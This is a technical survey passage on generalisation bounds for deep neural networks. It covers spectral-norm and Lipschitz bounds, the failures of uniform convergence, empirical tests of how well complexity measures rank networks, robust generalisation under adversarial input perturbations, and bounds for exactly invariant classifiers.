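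Margins alone were as uninformative as the product alone, since the distribution of raw margins looked similar for true and random labels. After division by the spectral complexity, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels than for true ones. The normalised margins were far larger on MNIST, where most methods reach a test error of about 1%, than on CIFAR-10. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, hardly changed the normalised margins on CIFAR-10.

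These results concern the order of the networks, not the value of the bound. Bartlett and colleagues rescaled the Lipschitz curves for the plot so that the two random-label curves met, and they used the bound to compare margin distributions instead of computing a single number. They also kept the architecture fixed and changed the data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bound correctly ranks networks of different depths or widths.

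### Convolutions and parameter counts

The theorem treats each layer as a full matrix, which makes the bound larger than necessary for convolutional layers. These layers apply the same small filters at every position in an image, so their matrices contain a separate copy of the filters for each position. With 3 by 3 filters on a 32 by 32 image, the (2,1) norm of the matrix is at least 341 times that of the filters. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (Graf, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of the bound that uses the norm of the filters instead. It also extends this version to residual networks by showing how to combine the covers of two functions into a cover of their sum.

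They give two different covers for a convolutional layer, and a comparison of the two shows when norms are the wrong quantity to use. Let q = (b‖X‖/r)², the number of draws in the proof above. The logarithm of the first cover's size is proportional to q and depends only logarithmically on the number of parameters. For the second it is the other way round. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 by 3 filters has 36,864 parameters. The logarithms are then:

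| q | Cover based on norms | Cover based on parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 112,000 | 679,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.2 million | 1.02 million |

In a deep network, q can easily be large. The later layers multiply the errors of the earlier ones, so the early layers need a very small r, and q grows with the square of the product of the later layers' spectral norms. In the cover based on the parameter count, this product appears only inside a logarithm. A bound based on Lipschitz constants can therefore be worse than one based on the parameter count, although bounds from parameter counts are usually vacuous too.

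Graf and colleagues describe the generalisation bounds that follow from such covers as typically vacuous, but they value the norms because these tend to rise with the difficulty of the task. When they trained an 18-layer residual network under limits on its Lipschitz constants and on the distance of its weights from their initial values, they could keep the norms surprisingly small without losing accuracy.

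### Measuring the layers on the training data

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be much larger than the Lipschitz constant of their composition. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 3. Each has a spectral norm of 3, so the product bound is 9, but the two layers together multiply every input by 0.3.

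Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, replace the product with two quantities that they measure on the training examples. The first, t, is the greatest Euclidean length of any training input or any hidden layer's output. The second, J, is the largest spectral norm of any interlayer Jacobian, the Jacobian of one layer's outputs with respect to the values in an earlier layer. For a network that classifies every training example correctly with margin γ, and with J and t at least 1, the main part of their simplified bound is

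(J/γ + D³J²) · t · (1 + Σ bᵢ^(2/3))^(3/2) / √n

where bᵢ now uses a reference of zero. A further term depends on the sum of the absolute weights in each layer. The bound grows as a power of the depth instead of exponentially, and it does not depend on the width except through the norms.

In the five-layer example, the most favourable values are J = 1 and t = 1. The margin-dependent part of the bound is then about 1/γ, compared with 16/γ for the earlier bound. But the part with D³ is about 130 at any margin, so this version is also vacuous. Wei and Ma attribute the bound's unusual form mainly to the simplification. Their full theorem uses each interlayer Jacobian separately instead of only the largest.

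The main difficulty in the proof is that small Jacobians on the training examples do not guarantee small Jacobians elsewhere. Restricting the class to networks with small Jacobians on the sample is not possible either, because the standard proofs require a class that does not depend on the sample. Wei and Ma solve this by changing the loss. Their augmented loss equals the original loss at inputs where the Jacobians and the hidden layers' outputs are within chosen limits. If any of these quantities exceeds its limit, the augmented loss rises, reaching 1 when the quantity is twice its limit. For example, an input with an original loss of 0.2 has an augmented loss of 0.6 if one quantity is 50% over its limit and the others are within theirs.

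The augmented loss is never lower than the original, so an upper bound on its expected value also holds for the original. If the limits equal the largest values on the training examples, the training loss does not change. Because the augmented loss is constant where the network is very steep, its Lipschitz constant depends on the limits and not on the product of the spectral norms. The limits must apply to the Jacobians between every pair of layers. Otherwise their effect could change abruptly from one input to the next and make the loss steep again.

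Wei and Ma tested whether these quantities matter in practice by training a 16-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer during training and usually improves generalisation. The leading term of their full bound was far larger without batch normalisation. They also report that a penalty on the Jacobians during training improved test performance. However, their theorem assumes smooth activations, which excludes the ReLU. A similar result for ReLU networks requires the inputs to the activations to stay away from zero, which Wei and Ma note does not hold in practice.

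### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that the bound of Bartlett and colleagues can increase as the training set grows, though even a bound that is far too large should decrease. They trained five-layer fully connected networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST, updating the weights after each example. They stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so that networks trained on different amounts of data were comparable.

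The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43). The product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^0.4. Despite the √n in the denominator, the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a closely related bound both grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, doubling the training set reduces the test error by about 26% and raises the bounds by about 60%.

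A larger γ did not remove the growth. Bounds based on the number of parameters do not grow this way, because their numerators do not depend on the data. Nagarajan and Kolter report that the growth in the norm-based bounds was less severe with larger training batches.

### An example where uniform convergence fails

All the bounds described so far use uniform convergence, the method of bounding the largest gap over a whole class of functions. Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the problem to this method and construct cases in which training works well but no bound of this kind can be informative.

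In the simplest case, a few coordinates of each input carry a weak signal that determines the label, +1 or −1. A very large number of other coordinates carry random noise with a total squared length of about 32. The classifier is linear, and its weights start at zero. It is trained for one step, which sets the weights to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

On a new input, the signal contributes 4 to the score in the direction of the correct label. The noise contributes little, because it is nearly at right angles to the noise in the training inputs. With 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates, its contribution has a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier errs on about 4 in 100,000 new inputs.

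On a training input, the noise also matches its copy in the weights, which adds 32 to the signal's 4 and gives a score of about 36 in the correct direction. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the labels, the signal still contributes 4 but the noise contributes −32, so the score is about −28 and the classifier gets every altered input wrong. Yet the altered inputs are just as probable a training set as the originals, because the noise is equally likely to have either sign.

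A uniform bound has to hold for every function in the class and for all training sets except a share δ. The theorem of Nagarajan and Kolter limits δ to at most a quarter, which is too small to exclude the altered version of every training set. The bound therefore has to cover a classifier that makes almost no errors on new data but misclassifies every example in one of the remaining training sets, so the bound must be close to 1. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all of which have a tiny error rate. Giving each function its own bound, for instance by measuring its Lipschitz constant after training, does not avoid the problem.

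Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same effect in a trained ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. The data lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and the label indicated the sphere. The network's test error fell roughly as 1/√n. But when they moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point, even with about 60,000 of them. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many small fluctuations near the training examples. The two constructed cases do not establish this for ordinary image data.

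The result has several limitations, some of which Nagarajan and Kolter note themselves. It applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions. A one-sided bound only has to ensure that the expected error is not much higher than the training error, so the altered training sets would not affect it, but they know of no easy way to make the existing methods one-sided. The result also does not rule out useful uniform bounds for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with an informative bound, although it is no longer the classifier that training produced.

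*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the result does not contradict the classical theorem that a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. Learnability is a property of a whole learning problem, whereas the examples concern one training algorithm and one distribution.

### Do the bounds rank networks correctly?

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 complexity measures. Their main experiment used 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values for seven settings: depth, width, batch size, learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They trained the networks to nearly the same training loss, since differences in fit could otherwise have explained differences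 in the generalisation gap.

Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by each measure and by generalisation gap, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of networks, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated. A measure can score well on this test just because it varies with depth, so they also calculated the correlation among networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results.

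| Measure | All networks | One setting at a time, average | Depth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 |
| Relative sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 |

The spectral bound, which is similar to that of Bartlett and colleagues, ranked about 77% of the pairs in the wrong order. It did worst on depth, because the deeper networks had smaller gaps but every additional layer multiplies the bound. Similarly, dropout usually reduced the gap but increased the norms.

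The path norm did much better. It combines the products of the weights along every path from an input to an output, so it reflects how the layers fit together. Its correlation over all networks is barely higher than the 0.362 Jiang and colleagues found for a hypothetical measure that detects only depth. But when one setting changes at a time, the path norm scores 0.311 and the depth measure scores 0.11. The best measure in the table, relative sharpness, is high when a small change in the weights, relative to their size, raises the training error to 10%. It does not depend on how the network responds to changes in its input.

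These results are compatible with the experiment with random labels, because Bartlett and colleagues varied only the labels, whereas Jiang and colleagues compared different networks trained on the same labels. Jiang and colleagues consider random labels an artificial way to produce differences in generalisation, which can lead to conclusions that don't carry over to normal training. They acknowledge that their own study covers only fairly small convolutional networks and two image collections, CIFAR-10 and the house-number images of SVHN.

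Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object that averages hide failures, because a theory that correctly predicts the effect of the learning rate but always gets the effect of depth wrong may still have a good average. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN in pairs of configurations that differed in only one respect, with ten random starting points per configuration. They checked whether 24 measures predicted which configuration would have the larger generalization gap, making 1.6 million comparisons in all.

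Every measure had at least one pair of configurations for which its prediction was wrong in all the comparisons. A single bad pair is enough to fail this severe standard, so the results for each type of change are more informative. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but some based on the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) increased with the size of the training set in some small networks, which agrees with what Nagarajan and Kolter found. Many measures failed for most changes in depth. Changes in width usually affected the gap too little to test the measures, and only 328 of 4,000 pairs differed by more than the random variation.

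On average, the spectral measures again did badly and the path norm did well. *Position* (2025) describes many measures of generalisation in deep learning as fragile.

Dziugaite and colleagues also explain why a norm can appear in a valid bound without causing good generalisation. For a linear classifier, multiplying the weights by a positive constant after training changes their norm but not the error rate. A small norm at the end of training can indicate that the data were easy to separate, and the bound relies on this connection. If someone changes the norm in another way, for example by adding layers or using dropout, the connection may no longer hold.

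The usual defence of vacuous bounds, which Dziugaite and colleagues discuss, is that their constants are loose and that their real purpose is to identify what matters or suggest better training methods. Loose constants can't explain a wrong ranking, because multiplying a measure by a constant doesn't change the order of the networks. The second part is harder to dismiss, because Wei and Ma took the idea for their Jacobian penalty from their bound, and the improvement in test performance they report doesn't depend on whether the bound is vacuous.

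## Bounds when an adversary may perturb each input

Suppose that, after training, an adversary who knows the network may move each input by a distance of up to ε to make the loss as large as possible. The robust loss of a network f on an example (x, y) is the worst loss that such a move can cause:

robust loss = max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x′), y)

If the loss counts errors, the robust loss is 1 when some permitted perturbation makes the network misclassify the input and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the robust error. The usual defence is adversarial training, which searches for a perturbation of each training example that raises the loss and trains the network on the perturbed examples.

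### Why the robust gap can be larger

The robust generalisation gap is the expected robust loss on new data minus the average robust loss on the training examples. In 2018, Yin and colleagues reported that adversarial training of a residual network on CIFAR-10 gave about 96% robust accuracy on the training images but 47% on test images. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a smaller gap for later methods, with robust accuracy of about 80% in training and 60% in testing. Robust accuracy is also well below ordinary accuracy, and *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) attributes a significant part of the difference to worse generalisation.

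The robust loss depends on how far each input is from the decision boundary, and training may increase this distance only for the training examples. Suppose a network labels every image correctly, but the boundary passes within ε of 2% of the training images and 30% of new ones. The gap between training and test error is then 0 for ordinary error and 0.28 for robust error. Yin and colleagues cite the problem of separating two spherical Gaussians in d dimensions, where a constant number of examples is enough for ordinary accuracy, but any method needs a number proportional to √d for robust accuracy.

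The robust generalization gap can be smaller than the standard one. If every input lies within ε of the decision boundary, the robust error is 1 on both training and new data, so the robust gap is 0.

The standard Rademacher bound still holds when the robust loss replaces the ordinary loss on both sides and Rad is replaced by the adversarial Rademacher complexity, Rad_ε, which is the Rademacher complexity of the class of robust losses. The perturbed inputs depend on the network, so they are not an independent sample, but the robust loss is a function of the original example, and the original examples are independent. We can bound Rad_ε directly or use a Lipschitz constant to avoid it.

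### The margin threshold

The Lipschitz approach starts from the margin, which is the smallest difference between the correct class's score and any other class's score. The difference between two scores is the inner product of the score vector and a vector with one entry 1, one entry −1 and zeros elsewhere, which has Euclidean length √2. If the score vector is L-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, each difference is √2·L-Lipschitz. Taking a minimum does not increase the Lipschitz constant, so the margin is also √2·L-Lipschitz.

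If a network has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of length ε can lower the margin by at most √2·L·ε, so a correct label cannot change if the margin exceeds this amount. The factor √2 is necessary in general, because a network that returns its two inputs as scores has L = 1, and a perturbation of length ε can change its margin by √2·ε.

For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the threshold is about 0.20. A perturbation of this length can change one colour value by 36 brightness steps, or 1,296 colour values by one step each. An image with a margin of 1.5 keeps its label under any perturbation shorter than 1.06 if L = 1, or shorter than 0.106 if L = 10. For an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on a 32 by 32 colour image, the perturbation can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, which raises the threshold for L = 1 to 2.46.

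To turn the threshold into a bound, we shift the ramp loss. Let it equal 1 for margins up to √2·L·ε and fall to 0 at γ + √2·L·ε. It is then never below the robust error count, and its slope is still 1/γ in magnitude. With probability at least 1 − δ,

robust error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + √2·L·ε + ordinary complexity term at margin γ + 3 · √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The complexity term does not depend on ε. Subtracting the same constant from every margin leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged, because the random signs that multiply the constant average to zero. The adversary affects only the first term, which is the share of training examples with margin at most γ. Suppose γ = 0.3, and 4% of the training margins are at most 0.3 and 9% are at most 0.5. Subtracting 0.20 from every margin raises the first term from 4% to 9%, because it then includes every example whose original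 margin was at most 0.5.

A cruder version of this argument, which uses the unshifted ramp loss, gives a much worse result. That loss has Lipschitz constant √2·L/γ, so a perturbation can raise it by at most √2·L·ε/γ, which is 0.67 in this example. Adding 0.67 to the average loss penalises even examples with very large margins. Khim and Loh (2018) discuss a similar choice for linear classifiers in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*. Their bound penalises only the training examples that an adversary can push below a required margin. They point out that penalising every example gives a loose bound when a good robust classifier exists.

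### Choosing L after training

The standard bound requires a loss function that does not depend on the sample, but the shifted ramp loss contains L. If we train a network, find that L = 3.7 and use that value in the loss, the loss depends on the sample and the theorem no longer applies. This problem doesn't arise if the network's design guarantees before training that L is at most 1.

Otherwise, we can fix a grid of possible values of L before training. For example, 100 values, each 10% larger than the one before, run from 0.01 to about 125. We apply the bound to each value with δ/100 in place of δ. By the union bound, which adds up the probabilities of failure, all 100 bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. After training, we round L up to the next value on the grid.

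With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, this raises the last term of the bound from 0.018 to 0.027, and rounding raises the threshold by at most 10%. Choosing γ from a second grid of 100 values raises the last term to 0.034. For any grid, L must come from a certified upper bound, because an estimate from samples may be lower than the true constant.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier we can calculate the robust loss exactly. Let the score be w · x and the label y = ±1, so that the margin is y(w · x). If the adversary can move x by up to ε, the lowest possible margin is

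y(w · x) − ε‖w‖*

where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights, which equals the Lipschitz constant of the score for the norm that measures the perturbation. For ℓ∞ perturbations it is the ℓ1 norm, because the adversary can move every coordinate by ε in the direction that hurts most. For ℓ2 perturbations it is the ℓ2 norm, and for ℓ1 perturbations the ℓ∞ norm. With w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the margin falls by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 respectively.

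Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, bound the complexity for perturbations in any ℓr norm and weights with ‖w‖p ≤ W. Let Rad be the Rademacher complexity of the ordinary margins and Rad_ε that of the lowest margins within the perturbation limit. Then

Rad_ε ≤ Rad + ε · W · κ / (2√n), where κ = max(1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p))

and Rad_ε is at least the larger of Rad and ε · W · κ / (2√2 · √n). For a loss with slope at most 1/γ, dividing the upper bound by γ gives a bound for the losses. Yin and colleagues had earlier treated the ℓ∞ case, with an added term twice as large.

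The proof is short. Let v be the average of the n random signs and u the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, each multiplied by its sign. Then Rad_ε is the expected maximum over w of

w · u − ε · v · ‖w‖*

The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, so the two parts can be bounded separately. The first part gives the ordinary complexity. The second part is largest at w = 0 if v is positive, and at the w with the largest dual norm, W · κ, if v is negative. The average size of v is at most 1/√n, and v is negative at most half the time, which gives the added term.

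For the lower bounds, reversing every random sign and replacing w with −w changes the expression to w · u + ε · v · ‖w‖* but does not change its expected maximum. Averaging the two versions cancels the ε term, so Rad_ε is at least Rad. A similar step cancels the u term and gives the other lower bound.

The added term exists because the dual norm of w can vary within the class. If it were the same for every permitted w, the adversary would subtract the same constant from every margin, and the complexity would not change.

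The factor κ shows how the two norms interact. For d = 3,072 its values are:

| Perturbation norm | Limit on ℓ1 norm of weights | Limit on ℓ2 norm | Limit on ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | 55.4 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 55.4 | 3,072 |

The dimension d has no effect if 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1. Awasthi and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the dual norm of the weights, for example the ℓ1 norm against ℓ∞ perturbations. If the limit is on a norm for which 1/r + 1/p < 1, the lower bound makes a dependence on d unavoidable.

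The unavoidable added term can still be small. With ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, weights of Euclidean norm at most 1 and n = 50,000, it is 0.0039. A 32 by 32 colour image with every value equal to 0.5 has Euclidean length 27.7, so the usual bound on the ordinary complexity for such images is 27.7/√50,000 = 0.124. The added term is about 3% of this. Increasing the number of pixels doesn't change this percentage, because the added term and the length of an image of fixed brightness both grow as √d.

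Yin and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by training linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images at 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels. The robust gap grew with the number of pixels. But they kept the Euclidean length of each image fixed, so every pixel of the enlarged version had half its original value. Since ε stayed the same, it grew relative to the pixel values, which made the adversary stronger. The result agrees with the formula but does not show that images are harder to classify robustly at higher resolution.

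They also found that penalizing the ℓ1 norm of the weights reduced the robust gap for both linear classifiers and a four-layer network. A strong penalty can also raise the training loss, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean a smaller robust error.

### The difficulty with deep networks

There is no simple formula for the worst perturbation of a deep network's input, and Awasthi and colleagues note that checking whether a model is robust at a single input is already NP-hard. Taking the maximum over perturbations also disrupts the proof of the layer-norm bound, which approximates the product of a weight matrix and a fixed set of inputs. The adversary chooses the inputs after seeing the network, so the inputs to each layer depend on the weights of every layer, including later ones.

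The dependence on d under ℓ∞ perturbations also remains. Yin and colleagues show that for ReLU networks whose layers' spectral norms have a product of at most s, the adversarial Rademacher complexity of the margins is at least a constant times s · (‖X‖/n + ε√(d/n)), where ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs. As in the linear case, the second term is much smaller than the first if the inputs' lengths are much greater than ε√d.

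For networks with one hidden layer of m units, Awasthi and colleagues analyse the worst perturbation directly. Their general bound contains the factor 1 + √(d(m + 1) · ln 36), which is about 3,360 for d = 3,072 and m = 1,024. For ReLU networks, they show that the worst perturbation depends on which hidden units it makes positive, negative or zero. A second bound replaces the large factor with counts of these sign patterns on the training data, but the counts are hard to bound.

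### Replacing the maximum with another loss

Khim and Loh replace the robust loss with a larger loss that contains no maximum. Their tree transform splits the network into separate paths from the first layer to the output, and the adversary may choose a different perturbation for each path. The worst choice on each path then has a simple formula. Apart from its dependence on the layer norms, the complexity grows only as the square root of the depth.

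The resulting loss can be far too large because the tree transform can perturb the same input differently on each path, which no real adversary can do. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs zero. If the correct label is +1 and x > ε, the tree transform lowers x by ε on the first path and raises it by ε on the second, which gives a score of −2ε, although no perturbation of the input can change the true score. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022) object in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* that this looseness grows exponentially with depth.

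For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues use a different substitute based on semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation that computers can solve efficiently. Both substitutes give a valid bound on the robust error on new data if we also calculate the training loss with the substitute. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* points out that neither bounds the gap between robust training loss and robust test loss.

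### Covering the perturbations

Mustafa and colleagues keep the true robust loss and replace the ball of perturbations with a finite grid. If the loss is Lipschitz in the perturbation, the highest loss on a fine enough grid is close to the highest loss over the whole ball. They add a copy of every training example for each perturbation in the grid and cover the ordinary losses on this enlarged sample. The enlarged sample is very large, but many covering bounds grow only logarithmically with its size.

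The Lipschitz constant therefore affects the grid's contribution to the bound only through a logarithm. For ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 in 3,072 dimensions, if the loss has Lipschitz constant 10 and an error of up to 0.05 is allowed, the grid needs seven points per coordinate, or 7^3,072 points. The square root of the logarithm of this number is 77. With a Lipschitz constant of 100, the grid needs 63 points per coordinate, but the square root rises only to 113. Most of the size of this term comes from the number of coordinates, d, which adds a factor of about √d to the bound. Even the bound for linear classifiers contains this factor, although the exact analysis of the binary case shows that it is unnecessary.

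The method also works for adversaries that change inputs in ways other than adding noise, such as rotating an image. Even slight rotations fall outside a small ℓ∞ ball, but a single angle describes each rotation, so the grid only needs to cover an interval of angles.

### Covering all possible inputs at once

*Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) removes the factor √d by covering the weights in a way that works for every input the adversary might choose. This works because two networks with similar ordinary losses throughout the ball also have similar robust losses. For example, suppose one network has a worst loss of 0.7, at a perturbed input x₁, and another has a worst loss of 0.5. The second network's loss at x₁ is at most 0.5, so the networks' ordinary losses at x₁ differ by at least 0.2, the gap between their worst losses.

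The sampling argument for the layer-norm bound can provide such a cover. If the absolute values of a layer's weights sum to at most a, an average of k matrices, each with one non-zero entry, can approximate the weight matrix to within a/√k, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. The error in the layer's output is then at most aB/√k for any input of length at most B that the adversary chooses.

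The definition in *Bridging the Gap* is weaker, because it allows the approximating matrix to depend on the input. One step of the paper's proof is therefore circular, because the adversary's input also depends on the approximating matrix. Choosing the matrix by its distance from the true weights, as above, repairs the step and gives the same bound up to a constant factor.

The main term of the bound for D layers is then, apart from logarithms,

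B · (s₁ · … · s_D) · (Σ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2) / (γ√n)

where sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i and B is now the greatest length of any perturbed training input. For images of length 27.7 and ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, B is at most 29.4, or 6% more than without an adversary. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the complexity of robust generalisation is nearly identical to that of ordinary generalisation.

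That conclusion is too strong. Similar upper bounds do not show that the true quantities are similar, and the measured gaps are very different. The bound also uses the sum of absolute weights, while the best version of the ordinary bound uses the (2,1) norm. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix of independent, normally distributed weights, the sum of absolute weights is about 25 times the (2,1) norm, although Xiao and colleagues describe the difference as relatively minor.

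The table compares the bounds for networks with D layers of m units, assuming that the ratio of the two norms in each bound is the same in every layer. It leaves out each bound's product of layer norms.

| Method | Loss | Depth | Width | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree transform (Khim and Loh) | substitute | √D | none | none |
| Worst perturbation (Awasthi and colleagues) | robust | one hidden layer only | √m | √d |
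| Cover of the perturbations (Mustafa and colleagues) | robust | at least D² | logarithmic | at least √d |
| Cover of the weights for all inputs (Xiao and colleagues) | robust | D^(3/2) | logarithmic | logarithmic |

All four bounds grow linearly with ε, mainly through the length of the perturbed inputs. The bound of Mustafa and colleagues also contains ε inside a logarithm. The entries for width and dimension show only explicit factors. Under ℓ∞ perturbations, the length of the perturbed inputs can include √d · ε. The tree transform instead uses the ℓ1 norm of the first layer's weights, which can implicitly include the same factor.

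### When the Lipschitz route loses more

For a linear classifier and Euclidean perturbations, the two routes give almost the same bound. Both subtract ε‖w‖ from the margin, because the Lipschitz constant of the score is ‖w‖. The direct route adds ε · W/(γ√n) to the bound. With W = 1, ε = 36/255, γ = 0.1 and n = 50,000, this term is 0.006. The Lipschitz route instead adds 0.009 for the grid of 100 values of L.

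The Lipschitz bound is much looser if L is defined for a different norm than the one that limits the perturbation. If the score is a single pixel value, ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 lower it by at most 0.031, but a bound that uses only the Euclidean Lipschitz constant must subtract 1.74 from the score. Using the Lipschitz constant for the ℓ∞ norm removes this loss.

With deep networks, a loose estimate of L usually matters more. For the earlier pair of layers with ε = 36/255, the threshold is 1.80 using the product bound of 9 and 0.06 using the true constant of 0.3. An example with a margin of 1.5 therefore counts as an error under the product bound but is safe under the true constant. Even the true global constant may be too large, because the fall in the margin depends only on how steep the network is within ε of the example.

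The direct route uses the robust training loss, so it avoids this problem if we can calculate that loss. An attack on the training examples finds only some damaging perturbations. If it fools the network on 20% of the examples, the robust training error is at least 20% but could be 60%, so using 20% could make the bound false. A valid bound needs a certified upper limit on the robust training loss, which a Lipschitz constant can provide. The direct route needs only a local constant for each training example, whereas the Lipschitz route needs a constant that also holds around new examples.

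The direct route can also give a larger complexity term. For the earlier five-layer network, the main term of the ordinary bound was 16/γ, and the Lipschitz route leaves it unchanged. If the sum of absolute weights in each layer is 25 times the (2,1) norm, the main term of the bound of Xiao and colleagues is about 400/γ. The margins of that network cannot exceed 45, so the direct bound is vacuous even without constants and logarithms. Including those factors makes the bound from the Lipschitz route vacuous too.

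With a separate test set, the threshold √2·L·ε is useful without a complexity term. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly with a margin above this threshold, and papers on networks with small Lipschitz constants usually report it. For 10,000 test images not used to train the network or choose L, this share is within 0.014 of its expected value with probability at least 95%.

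## Bounds for models that are exactly invariant

A small Lipschitz constant does not make a network invariant, because a transformation that keeps the label can move the input far. For example, shifting a 32 by 32 greyscale checkerboard of zeros and ones sideways by one pixel, with wraparound, moves it a Euclidean distance of 32.

Exact invariance is therefore a further assumption about the network, and it reduces what a proof has to cover. If the network gives both checkerboards the same output, they can share a cell in the covering theorem even though they are far apart.

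### One cell for all versions of an input

*Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2017) describes the input space as a base space combined with T transformations, one of which is the identity. Every input is t(x) for some x in the base space and some transformation t. For example, the base space might contain centred images, with shifts as the transformations. The input t(x) always has the same true label as x.

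Their theorem also assumes that L is at most 1 in the Euclidean norm, and that every training input is on the correct side of the decision boundary and at least 2r away from it. A margin of 2√2·r guarantees this distance. (Sokolić and colleagues multiply the margin by √2 where they should divide by it, which makes the distance look twice as large as it is.) Let N be the number of balls of radius r that cover all the inputs, and k the number of classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new data is then at most

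√(2kN ln 2 / n) + √(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

For an invariant network, the same bound holds with N₀, the number of balls that cover the base space, in place of N.

The proof merges cells by taking each ball in the cover of the base space and putting every transformed version of its contents into one cell. Two inputs in this cell, t(x) and t′(x′), may be far apart, but x and x′ are at most 2r apart, and the network gives the transformed inputs the same outputs as x and x′. The predicted label is therefore constant in any cell that contains a training input, and the rest of the covering argument stays the same.

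The first term of the bound shrinks by a factor of √(N/N₀). Sokolić and colleagues prove that this factor is at least √T if different transformations send any two base inputs more than 2r apart and no transformation brings two base inputs closer together. No ball can then contain points from two transformed copies of the base space, and covering each copy takes at least N₀ balls, so N is at least T · N₀.

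Exact invariance helps very little if the transformations barely move the input. Suppose the base space is the interval from 0 to 1 and r = 0.05, so that 10 balls cover it. If the only transformation adds 5 to the input, the input space consists of two separate intervals and needs 20 balls. If it adds 0.01, the input space is the interval from 0 to 1.01, and 11 balls are enough. A network with a small Lipschitz constant gives nearly the same output for x and x + 0.01 even if it isn't exactly invariant.

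Sokolić and colleagues checked the conditions on 16 by 16 images of simple shapes. When the base space is a cross, a circle, a corner and a curve, and the transformations are all 256 shifts with wraparound, the conditions hold for r below 0.375, so the first term falls by a factor of at least 16. But if the base space is only the cross and the circle and the transformations are quarter turns, the factor is 1, because turning these shapes doesn't change them. The checkerboard is nearly as bad, because its 1,024 shifts produce only two different images.

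Dividing N by T has the same effect on the first term as multiplying n by T, so invariance under T transformations helps at most as much as having T times as much data. The gain of √T also depends on keeping r fixed, which is reasonable here because the margin determines r. The earlier version of the covering theorem also has a width term, and when we choose r to minimise the total, the best bound falls only by a factor of about T^(1/(d+2)). For four quarter turns in ten dimensions, this is a reduction of 11%.

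### Experiments with rotated digits and small photographs

To test the √T prediction, Sokolić and colleagues rotated each MNIST digit by a random multiple of 180, 90 or 45 degrees, which gives 2, 4 or 8 transformations. Using between 1,000 and 50,000 training images, they compared an ordinary convolutional network with an invariant version that passes every rotated copy of an image through the same layers and averages the results.

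The invariant network was always more accurate, and its generalisation gap was much smaller, especially with few training images. Its gap was about the same for all three sets of rotations, whereas the ordinary network's gap grew with the number of rotations. The ratio between the two gaps roughly followed √T, which is 1.4, 2 and 2.8 for the three sets. The ordinary network's gap was larger than this ratio implies when the training set was small, and smaller when it was large. Sokolić and colleagues conjecture that the ordinary network learns to be partly invariant when trained on enough rotated digits.

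The agreement is encouraging, but the theorem does not predict it, because √T is the ratio of two upper bounds and the true gaps could have any ratio. The training also did nothing to keep L below 1. A control experiment supports the explanation more directly. Replacing each digit with the average of its rotated copies, so that the images no longer changed under rotation, made the two networks perform equally well.

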